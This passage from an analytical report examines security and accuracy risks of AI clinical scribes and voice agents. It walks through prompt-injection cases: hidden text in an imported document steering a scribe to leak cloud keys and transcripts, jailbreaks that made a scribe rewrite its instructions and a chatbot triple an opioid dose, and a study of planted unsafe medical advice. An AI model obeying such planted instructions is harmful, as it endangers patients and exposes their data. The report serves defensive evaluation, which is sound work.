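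The clinician then imports the document, a routine task. According to HiddenLayer, the vendor's software did not screen it for prompt injection, and the model's instructions were too weak to stop it from following the hidden text. The attacker could therefore control what the model sent to the service that turned notes into PDF files.

This service had its own serious flaw. HiddenLayer says the vendor's service could read internal files and settings and find other systems on the internal network. HiddenLayer does not explain the bug, but such services have a common weakness. Many of them build a document from code and fetch any picture or file the code refers to. If the service does not restrict what it fetches, someone who controls the code can make it copy a private file from its own server into the document.

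According to HiddenLayer, those settings contained the vendor's access keys for Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud, database passwords, private keys, and keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and the payment company Stripe. The exposure also covered connections to hospital record systems, including Epic, and every transcript from the previous two weeks. At two million patients a week, those transcripts could cover about four million consultations. The attacker could get the data out by hiding it in a PDF that looked normal to the clinician.

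Most of the damage in this account comes from the PDF service and the keys it could access. The attack went through the model, but a model that follows a hidden instruction can do little harm if the next program rejects malformed input and has no passwords to reveal. Someone might also have reached the same PDF flaw by typing into a note, without prompt injection, though HiddenLayer does not discuss this.

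The vendor's website listed two widely used security standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and compliance with American, European and Canadian privacy laws (HIPAA, GDPR and PIPEDA). HiddenLayer argues that none of these requires protection against prompt injection.

There is reason for caution about the case, because HiddenLayer sells defences against this kind of attack and ends its account with an invitation to book a demonstration. HiddenLayer does not name the vendor, so outsiders cannot check the claims or ask for the vendor's version. The title refers to a "breach", but the account describes no theft. HiddenLayer also doesn't say whether it told the vendor, whether the vendor fixed the flaws, or how often the hidden instruction worked. The detailed list of keys suggests that the researchers saw the server's settings, but much of the account describes what an attacker could do rather than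 what the researchers did.

Each step is technically plausible, and the Copilot flaw shows that a similar chain existed in another major product. The case is therefore good evidence that a scribe can be dangerous in this way, but we can't reliably estimate from it how many are.

### Words spoken in the room

HiddenLayer's attack entered through documents. A spoken version would be harder to hide because the clinician would hear it, and the instruction would have to be transcribed accurately enough to work. Another well-known security test of a scribe also didn't involve speech. Green, in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, reports that the security company Mindgard typed prompts into Heidi, a scribe used in New Zealand's emergency departments, and got it to rewrite its own instructions and then produce a methamphetamine recipe and advice on making bombs. This shows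 that a user could jailbreak the scribe, but not that a patient could change a note by talking.

A speaker may be able to influence a summary without instructing the model. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (2025) argues that people in meetings can choose phrases that AI summaries are likely to pick up, and can benefit from speaking near the start or end. Someone seeking compensation for an injury would have a motive to try this with a scribe. But the argument relies on research into how models summarise text, and concerns meetings, not consultations.

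*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment with clinical speech. Three medical students acted out five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, with an interpreter who made 20 scripted mistakes. The researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes and counted how many mistakes reached the notes.

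| Interpreter's mistakes | Reached scribe A's notes | Reached scribe B's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left something out | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Changed something | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Added something | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **All mistakes** | **11 of 20** | **12 of 20** |
| When interpreting the patient | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| When interpreting the clinician | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Both scribes received the original words as well as the interpreter's version. Scribe A sometimes used the original. For example, it recorded a child's wheezing that the interpreter had left out. But when a patient said "three months ago" and the interpreter said "more than three months ago", both scribes wrote the interpreter's version.

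These were mistakes, not attacks, and nobody gave the scribes an instruction. They still matter for security because an interpreter or relative could deceive the clinician by mistranslating on purpose, which takes no technical skill. Additions, which come closest to planting a false fact, got through least often, but four examples are too few to rely on. The totals include some doubtful cases, such as a scribe recording that a patient had denied a symptom that the interpreter never asked about. Without these, the rates fall from 55% to 45% for scribe A and from 60% to 55% for scribe B. The test took place in August 2025, and vendors may have changed both products since.

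### Planted instructions and medical advice

There are better measurements of how models respond to planted medical instructions in text. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) covers 216 dialogues, of which 108 contained an attack and the rest were controls. The 94.4% success rate in the abstract applies only to the dialogues with an attack, 102 of which succeeded. The models made the unsafe recommendation in four of the controls.

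Each dialogue had six turns, from the first complaint to follow-up advice. At the third turn, software added hidden instructions to the patient's message. Some used the patient's circumstances to make an unsafe treatment sound reasonable, while others cited invented guidelines or research. An attack counted as a success if the model recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth turn. At the sixth turn, the unsafe advice was still present in 75 of the 108 dialogues.

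The researchers tested 12 scenarios three times each on three small models. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the bad advice every time, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 attempts. The overall success rate combines attacks with very different potential harms. Of the 108 attacks, 45 promoted red ginseng, and all 45 succeeded. At the other extreme, nine attacks promoted thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each recommended it all three times, while Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times.

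In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models with a refined attack. It succeeded in all five attempts on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These results prove that the attack was possible, but five attempts per model on one scenario give only a rough estimate of its success rate. Newer models have since surpassed all six models.

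The paper also appears to have swapped two results. It reports that 33 of 36 attacks succeeded in the most dangerous scenarios and 42 of 45 in the next group, but it lists five scenarios (45 attacks) in the most dangerous group and four (36 attacks) in the next. The correct rate for the most dangerous scenarios would then be 93.3% instead of 91.7%, which does not affect the conclusion.

The 94.4% figure should not be applied to scribes, because the study used text, had no clinician to review the advice, and let the attacker rewrite the patient's own message. In the test on larger models, this access represented malicious code in the patient's browser. Such an attacker might be able to change the answer on the screen without manipulating any model. Models are also trained to follow users' requests, whereas a scribe receives a referral letter as material to summarise, so an instruction hidden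 in the letter might succeed less often.

Bad advice also has to get past other software before it becomes a prescription, which is the main issue in a dispute over Doctronic, an American telehealth company. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that Mindgard fed the company's public text chatbot fake regulatory updates, and the chatbot then tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin. Doctronic also runs a pilot in Utah in which its AI renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

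Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied that text in a chat does not authorise a prescription. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), he explains that the Utah system can only renew drugs a patient already takes, from a list of 190, and checks doses against outside databases. It does not renew controlled drugs such as OxyContin. If the software enforces those rules, Pavelle is right that tricking the model would change only what it writes. Mindgard did not test the Utah system, so the evidence for those limits comes from the company and the state office that runs the pilot with it.

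### Why a false entry outlasts the session

Most manipulations of Doctronic's chatbot disappeared when the session ended, but changes written into clinical notes lasted, according to SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn*. People who later use the patient record will rely on a false entry as if it were true.

Suppose a planted instruction makes the scribe write that the man with chest pain still takes his blood thinner, and the physician approves the note. A week later a cardiologist's letter repeats the claim, and a hospital discharge summary copies it from the letter. Three documents now agree, but all depend on one false line, which looks checked because the physician approved it. If the man notices the mistake and the first clinic corrects its note, the letter and the discharge summary remain wrong until someone corrects them too.

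Even careful readers may miss an error for a long time. If each of ten readers had an independent 10% chance of noticing it, the chance that all ten would miss it would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In practice their chances are not independent, because someone who sees the same claim in three documents has less reason to doubt it.

A scribe that reads old notes as background for a new one can repeat the false entry under a new date. Correcting the note would not remove the hidden instruction in the planted document. If the planted document is still in the file, that instruction could take effect again whenever a model reads it.

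Ordinary errors may also stay in records if patients do not catch them, according to a patient watchdog's warning cited in The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

False entries can also undermine safeguards outside the model. A program that checks a new prescription against the patient's list of medicines will give the wrong answer if the list is wrong. Doctronic says its Utah system confirms earlier prescriptions in a state database, which a false line in a clinical note should not affect.

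### Pipecat: a stranger could end calls

Software around a voice agent can also misuse its privileges when no model is involved. Pipecat is an open-source framework, or collection of ready-made code, for building voice agents. *CVE-2026-54695* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, describes a weakness in Pipecat's development runner, a program for testing agents.

When a phone provider connects a call to the runner, it sends an identifier for that call. The runner accepted identifiers without checking who had sent them. When the session ended, it used the operator's account with the phone provider to hang up the call with that identifier. A stranger with no access to the account could therefore make the runner end somebody else's call.

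According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2878* (2026), a fuller account of the flaw, the attack worked only if the runner was reachable from an untrusted network and held credentials for Twilio, Telnyx or Plivo, three phone providers. The attacker also needed the identifier of a call in progress. By default the runner accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but developers commonly give it a public address so that phone providers can reach it. A bank that used Pipecat's code without exposing this testing program would not have been vulnerable to the attack.

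The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which counts as "high". The score combines eight judgements.

| Part of the score | Rating | What it means here |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can connect from elsewhere |
| Attack complexity | High | Success depends on conditions such as knowing a call's identifier |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account |
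| User interaction | None | Nobody has to click on or approve anything |
| Scope | Changed | The flaw is in the runner, but the harm reaches the phone account |
| Confidentiality | None | The attacker learns no data |
| Integrity | Low | The attacker can make a limited unauthorised change |
| Availability | High | The attacker can cut off calls |

The standard formula turns the first four ratings into an exploitability value, here 2.22, and the last three into an impact value, 4.72. When the scope is "changed", the score is

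1.08 × (2.22 + 4.72) ≈ 7.5

The score depends heavily on attack complexity, and would be 9.3 ("critical") if the attacker did not need a call's identifier or any other special conditions. If the harm stayed within the runner, the score would be 6.5 ("medium"). The "high" rating for availability seems overstated, because the attacker needs a separate identifier for each call. None of these numbers measures how many banks or clinics exposed the program.

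Pipecat fixed the flaw in version 1.4.0. *CVE-2026-54695* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, classifies the flaw as missing authorisation and gives a publication date of 9 July 2026.

An earlier flaw in the same runner could have been worse. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44716*, when developers started the runner with a file-sharing option, anyone who could reach it over the network could read any file the runner could, including stored credentials. An attacker who found credentials for the phone provider could have used that account directly, instead of relying on the runner to hang up calls. Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw.

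### Dialogflow CX: one agent opened others

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build voice and text agents for financial services, health care and other uses, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). The security company Varonis found a flaw, which it named Rogue Agent, through which someone allowed to edit one agent could take control of others.

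Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) traces the problem to Code Blocks, a feature that lets developers add their own programs to an agent. Google ran these programs in one environment shared by all agents using Code Blocks in the same customer project. A program could overwrite the file that controlled how every other Code Block in that environment ran. An attacker who replaced that file could read the other agents' conversations and make those agents send messages the attacker had written, such as a request to re-enter a password.

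For example, a hospital might use one agent to answer questions about parking and another to take payments, with both agents using Code Blocks in the same project. A contractor with permission to edit only the parking agent could have read what patients told the payment agent, because the two agents shared an environment.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed a specific editing permission on at least one agent that used Code Blocks. A caller could not exploit it by talking to the agent, nor could a stranger on the internet without an account. The Hacker News (2026) concludes that the realistic attackers were malicious insiders and people who had taken over a developer's account. The flaw was much harder to exploit than the Pipecat flaw, but it could do much more harm because the attacker could steal conversations and impersonate the bank or clinic.

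Varonis reported the problem to Google in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. Varonis had tested the attack only in its own Google Cloud environment and knew of no criminal use. eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* (2026) reports that Google also knew of no compromised customer systems and said that customers did not need to take action.

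The absence of known attacks is only moderately reassuring. According to Varonis, an attacker could replace the shared file and then restore the original Code Block, and the logs available to customers would not record the replacement. The logs would still record who had used the editing permission and when, so Varonis advises customers to check older logs for unusual edits to their agents. Google may have had better records because it managed the shared environment, but eWeek found no Google security advisory that would let outsiders judge what Google had checked.

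## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

AI scribes and voice agents mishear words, invent statements, leave things out, attribute remarks to the wrong person and misjudge what callers want. Such errors are common in scribes' drafts. Physicians in a Californian pilot judged that 5.3% of the drafts they checked could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. An audit of three commercial scribes found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes, though reviewers who accepted suspected failures more readily would have reported a much higher figure. Clinicians are supposed to catch these errors before signing, but in one experiment doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts.

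### Where the errors come from

A speech recogniser chooses the words that best fit the sound, but it is biased towards words that were common in its training material. Drug names are rare in ordinary speech, so it may replace them with more familiar words. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of using a scribe in Dutch, reports that the stomach drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol became a statement that the patient was having no fun. Any clinician would notice these errors. Replacing one drug name with another is more dangerous because the sentence still seems medically plausible.

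Errors also arise after transcription, when the language model writes the note. It can omit a fact that is in the transcript or fill a gap with a likely detail. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the audit of three scribes, tested one product on written transcripts instead of sound. That product could not mishear anything, but 21.3% of its notes still contained a verified failure.

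A scribe has to work out who is speaking and whom they are speaking about. If it mixed up the man with chest pain and his daughter, it might record his penicillin allergy as hers. In the Californian pilot, one draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of British GPs, found that 38% of the 141 who used scribes saw more errors when several patients or carers were in the room.

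### How a speech model writes text from silence

Whisper, an openly available speech recogniser from OpenAI, predicts its transcript one fragment at a time, as a language model does, but uses the audio as well as the text it has already written. When speech is clear, the audio largely determines the next fragment. During silence, the audio provides little information, so the model predicts whatever usually comes next in transcripts.

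As a made-up example, suppose that after a pause the model gives "Thank" a 30% probability and stopping 25%. It writes "Thank", then almost certainly "you", and the transcript now contains a sentence that nobody said. The sentence is fluent because the model learned from fluent text.

In the best-known study of this problem, from 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on the language disorder aphasia, through Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. That is roughly 50 harmful transcripts in 13,000.

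Later tests used recordings with no speech. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that Whisper large-v3, a later version, produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. The text often consisted of fillers, repeated acknowledgements or phrases typical of subtitles. This rate can't be compared directly with the 2024 rate, because the 2024 clips contained speech.

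Noise next to speech can have the same effect. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech, a combination already known to cause many hallucinations. Consultations have many stretches of non-speech sound, such as when the physician types or listens to the patient's chest.

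Developers have partial remedies. Whisper now has a setting that skips long silences, but it may not skip pauses filled with background noise. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* proposes training on audio without speech, and points to two Malay versions of Whisper already trained partly on such audio. Developers also trained a smaller model, Distil-Whisper, on transcripts that Whisper had written, so it may have inherited the weakness. All these results concern Whisper and models derived from it, so a hospital cannot use them to estimate how often a scribe built on a different recogniser invents text.

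### Why a good average can hide a dangerous error

Developers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution replaces one word with another, a deletion leaves a word out, and an insertion adds one. Suppose a physician says "fifteen milligrams" during a visit of 1,500 words and the transcript reads "fifty milligrams". This substitution adds 1/1,500, or about 0.07%, to the error rate. A second transcript that has the right dose but leaves out 75 words of "um" and "you know" has an error rate of 5%. By this measure, the harmless transcript is 75 times worse than the one that could lead to an overdose.

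The measure is also undefined for silence, because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. Researchers who study invented text therefore count how often the model writes anything.

A low average error rate can also hide serious errors. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with a camera recorded simulated medication histories and got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, or about 2%. Among those errors, it recorded a patient's prawn allergy as no known allergies and a drug strength of 145 mg as 160 mg.

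### Errors in simulated consultations

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reports a test of two commercial AI scribes. A senior physician edited transcripts of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, which a medical resident and a researcher read aloud to the scribes. Residents then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them, an average of 2.9 per note across all 44. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

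A second 2025 study, led by Taylor Anderson, tested five scribes and found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, according to Federal Practitioner.

Fox and colleagues' audit is larger and more recent. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. Some consultations came from public collections with real clinicians and actors as patients, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. AI models flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two further AI reviewers then checked these, with instructions to reject any they could reasonably dispute, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes.

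| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
| Patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Patient takes nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| Clinician offers a choice of two antibiotics | Two antibiotics prescribed |
| Heart tracing still to be arranged | Heart tracing done in clinic that day |
| Telephone call with no examination | Examination findings |
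| Clinician suggests a thumb splint, then immediately corrects himself | Thumb splint applied |
| Patient with chest pain gives an inaudible answer about allergies | Aspirin allergy |

The last error could have led a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. As in that case, the scribes often filled a gap with a specific detail instead of marking it as unknown. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

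Scribes connected to a hospital's records would avoid some of these mistakes because they would already have the patient's name and sex. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure from 31.3% to 24.8%.

The most useful part of the study may be its test of the reviewers. For 115 of the notes, Fox and colleagues changed only who judged the possible errors or what instructions the judge had.

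| Reviewer | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Stricter AI model, told to reject anything disputable | 27.8% |
| More lenient AI model, same instructions | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, told to flag what a reasonable reviewer would correct | 96.5% |

A vendor could therefore advertise a low error rate and a critic could publish a high one from the same notes. None of the four figures is the true rate. A physician who took part in the study upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 they reviewed. But the two also judged all 13 rejected errors they were shown to be real, which suggests that the strict count misses some mistakes. The lead author is affiliated with Composo, which evaluates AI systems and so benefits if buyers worry about quality. Fox and colleagues released their instructions and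 findings for others to check.

### Errors in real clinics and approved products

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Californian pilot at UC Davis Health in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented text in 11.5%, and real information that was wrongly included or credited to the wrong person in 9.3%. Nineteen drafts contained an error they considered a serious or imminent risk. One said a patient had diabetes when the patient did not.

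These figures come from real patients, so they are more relevant to a hospital than simulated results would be. But they are probably too low, because they cover only the errors the physicians noticed in their own notes. The physicians were also volunteers, and the product is now more than two years old.

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 AI scribes for its clinicians to buy. Each vendor had produced notes from the same two simulated recordings. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, nine invented content, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note. The vendors generated the notes unobserved and signed statements that they had not edited them, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted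 the best result.

All 20 won approval anyway. Accuracy counted for 4% of the score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) adds that the results apply to tools in use up to summer 2025 and that the technology has been changing quickly.

User complaints show what kinds of error occur in practice, but not how often. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined feedback from a large US hospital system. Of 390 safety-related comments, 18.5% concerned medication and 9.5% concerned statements or facts attributed to the wrong person. Only 55 of 470 physicians wrote any comments, and one of them wrote 151.

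Human notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found invented text in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In a study by the US Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits, and 30 raters scored them without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). But the clinicians were writing for a study, and notes written at the end of a busy clinic might have scored lower.

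It is still unclear how many patients have been harmed by AI scribes' errors. *AI Scribes in Health Care*, a 2025 editorial by Leung, Coristine and Benis, points out that nobody systematically collects the data needed to find out.

### Accents, languages and speech impairments

Average accuracy can hide poor results for some speakers. Balic and Hijazi's Cisco blog post, *Why reliable voice AI starts with continuous testing*, gives the hypothetical example of a system that is 95% accurate overall but only 70% accurate for non-native speakers. If those speakers made up a tenth of callers, accuracy for everyone else would be about 97.8%, and non-native speakers would face an error rate more than 13 times as high.

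Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invented text more often for people who paused longer, which is a symptom of aphasia. This is consistent with the mechanism, since each long pause gives the model another chance to add words nobody said. A patient recovering from a stroke may also find it harder to notice and correct the mistake.

The evidence on accents from the Veterans study is weaker. Of its five visits, two included accented speech, one had background noise and in one both people wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted a news report on the study, gives these average quality scores:

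| Visit | Clinicians' notes | Scribes' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 |
| Patient and clinician with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 |
| Patient and clinician in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 |

Only the difference for masks was statistically significant. That doesn't show that scribes handle accents well, because each visit had different content and nobody recorded the same visit with and without an accent. The scores also measure the quality of the whole note, so a single misheard dose might barely change them.

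Buyers could ask for better evidence. Ontario required vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results, so it approved 20 scribes without finding out whether they worked equally well for patients with different accents. Fox and colleagues tested only English. When a patient speaks through an interpreter, the interpreter's mistakes can also end up in the note, as in Rabotin's experiment.

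### When a bank's agent misjudges the request

A voice agent can transcribe every word correctly and still do the wrong thing. Balic and Hijazi describe a bank customer who says she doesn't recognise a transaction. The agent treats this as a routine balance enquiry instead of a fraud report. The word error rate for that call is zero, but the customer may believe she has alerted the bank while the thief keeps spending.

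Cisco gives no error rate for its example, so the example shows only how the failure happens. A bank could easily overlook this failure. Suppose its agent takes 130,000 calls a month, as the National Bank of Greece expects Sofia to, and 1% of callers are reporting fraud. If the agent misjudges 2% of those 1,300 reports, 26 victims a month don't get help, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 percentage points. Leaving fraud to human staff, as the Greek bank does, helps only if the agent recognises which callers to pass to them.

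An average error rate can hide errors in payees' names and in amounts in the same way. A bank would need separate error rates for payees, amounts and fraud reports to know how its agent performs on the most important parts of a call.

### How well clinicians catch errors in drafts

Official guidance on AI scribes treats the clinician's check as the main safeguard, according to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a 2026 analysis of that guidance. Experiments suggest this check may be unreliable.

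The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts of replies to patients' written messages. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy.

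Physicians might do better with a scribe's note because they took part in the conversation, which should help them recognise a false statement. Biro argues that omissions are harder to catch, because the clinician has to remember what the note left out, possibly after seeing several more patients. In the Californian pilot, half of the quality checks happened more than 3.9 hours after the visit.

Experience seems to help physicians catch errors in AI drafts. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false entry, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. A single error isn't enough to give a reliable detection rate.

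People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's assessment. When the assessment was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Reading a mammogram is a different task from checking a note, though, and wrong suggestions were unusually frequent in this test.

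With older dictation systems, a professional transcriptionist often corrected the draft before the doctor reviewed it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, a 2018 study, counted 3,892 errors in 75 machine-transcribed discharge summaries. Transcriptionists reduced the count to 195, and the doctors who then reviewed and signed the summaries reduced it to 163. Doctors did better with 83 office notes, where their review reduced the count from 128 to 53. Many of these errors were trivial, but the transcriptionists did most of the correcting, and an AI scribe that sends its draft straight to the physician skips that step.

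It is hard to tell from routine data how carefully clinicians read drafts. Taylor and colleagues found that physicians left 14.9% of 960 drafts unedited. Some of those drafts may have needed no changes, since physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they formally rated. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, which analysed 200 notes, shows that clinicians correct names, doses and test details, but a record of edits doesn't include the errors they missed.

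Software can take over part of the checking, but it also struggles with the omissions that clinicians find hardest to spot. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues describe, AI reviewers were good at spotting added or altered content in notes but performed close to chance at detecting missing facts. The most sensitive of the improved methods caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

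### How ordinary errors help an attacker

Attackers can learn from ordinary failures which weaknesses to exploit. If a bank's agent often confuses two similar company names, most customers won't notice because they pay neither company. A fraudster who discovers the confusion could try to collect payments under the wrong name. As with spoofing detectors, good average accuracy does not protect against such attacks. Made-up output is less useful to an attacker because it is hard to control what a model invents.

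Frequent software errors also make attacks harder to recognize, because a reviewer can mistake a planted entry for an ordinary error. If 5.3% of drafts contained a serious ordinary error, as in the Californian pilot, and one in 10,000 contained an entry planted by the methods described earlier, then 10,000 drafts would include about 530 ordinary errors and one attack. A reviewer who blamed the software every time would be right in 530 of 531 cases, but would delete the planted entry without telling the security team, and the attacker could try again with another note.

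The recording alone would not always show whether a false sentence came from an attack or from the model's own error. A sentence planted through hidden text in an imported letter would be missing from the recording, as would one that the model invented. To find the cause, the hospital would also need the letter and everything else that the model received. Somebody would have to notice the false sentence first, and a tired clinician who overlooks ordinary errors is unlikely to do better with one that an attacker has worded to look routine.

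## What do vendors disclose, and how does it compare with independent research?

Vendors publish a good deal about how accurate their voice models are and how well they avoid harmful content, but much less about how well they resist attacks. OpenAI's July 2026 safety document for its GPT-Live models has scores for eight kinds of harmful content and none for prompt injection or misuse of tools. Google's March 2026 document for a live voice model has no safety figures at all. Independent researchers do measure attacks, but usually in their own test setups without a real bank's other controls, and neither their results nor the vendors' figures measure the risk of a product in use.

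### Kinds of disclosure

| Disclosure | Who checks it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| System or model card, a developer's account of a model and its testing | Mostly the developer | How the model did on tests the developer chose |
| Product documentation | The vendor | What the product is meant to do, and which settings the customer controls |
| Certificate or audit report | An outside auditor | That the company follows certain procedures |
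| Customer case study | Usually nobody | That at least one customer uses the product and likes it |
| Security advisory | The vendor, the finder of the flaw or a public database | That a particular flaw existed in particular versions |
| Threat report | The security firm that wrote it | That an attack is possible, or that the firm believes it has seen one |

Product documentation is often the most candid of these disclosures. Microsoft warned that its verification service was not intended to distinguish a live person from a recording, which is more useful to a bank assessing the risk of voice clones than any certificate. Security advisories are also useful. Pipecat's advisory named the affected versions and the conditions for an attack, so developers could work out whether they were exposed. The lack of an advisory is little evidence that a product has had no flaws, since eWeek found none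 from Google for the Dialogflow flaw that Google had repaired.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers GPT-Live-1, then the default voice model for paying ChatGPT users, and a smaller version. OpenAI tested both on recordings that users had agreed to share, after removing personal details. It also tested them on synthetic speech made from difficult requests, which it wrote based on its own safety rules.

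The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the older model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI does not define the scores, but they appear to be the share of acceptable responses.

| | Real requests, older model | Real requests, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic requests, older model | Synthetic requests, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
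| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

OpenAI built the first test from cases that its older models had handled badly, so, as it warns, the scores don't show how well the models perform in everyday use. This selection also favors the new model. For example, an old and a new model could be equally good, each mishandling 100 of 1,000 requests, with unrelated failures. On a test made up of only the old model's failures, the old model would score 0%, while the new one would mishandle about ten and score 90%. The effect in OpenAI's test must be much smaller, because the older model still got most of the cases right, but it may explain some of the increase from 0.74 to 0.97.

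OpenAI says the drop in emotional reliance is not statistically significant but does not give the number of requests. Even allowing for rounding, a drop of that size would normally be significant with more than about 400 requests per model, so the test probably used fewer.

OpenAI does not describe the cases behind its "personal data" score, the one that seems most relevant to a bank. A general rule about content also can't solve a bank's problem, because the right response depends on who is calling. Reading out Anna's balance is correct if Anna is calling but a serious failure if the caller is a fraudster. In the VAmoS Bench tests, most agents told a caller which of his security answers was wrong. A sentence like "that date of birth doesn't match" contains nothing that a content filter would look for.

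### What the red team tried

OpenAI also had internal and external testers attack the models in several languages. The testers worked without the surrounding safeguards, such as the software that can interrupt a reply or end a conversation, which made this a stricter test of the models themselves. They began before OpenAI had given the models any safety training and did two more rounds as it added protections.

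The testers covered impersonation, speaker identification, scams and altered audio, all relevant to banks, but OpenAI gives no figures for any of them. It reports that the models already followed its rules on voice cloning and impersonation, and that later rounds of testing found the fixes for other problems to be robust. A reader can't tell how many altered recordings the testers tried, or whether they optimised the sound as Chen and colleagues did.

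Some of these terms also mean something different in banking. Speaker identification here probably means getting the model to name a person from their voice, which threatens privacy. OpenAI had already evaluated an earlier model for this risk and for unauthorised voice generation, in work published with its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). Neither test measures whether a clone made with other software would pass a bank's identity check.

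According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), supported audio from GPT-Live has, since 31 July 2026, carried a hidden signal, or watermark, that OpenAI's public tool can detect. This could help an investigator trace a recording to OpenAI. It would not help identify the cloned voices in the Hong Kong study, because those were made with open-source programs.

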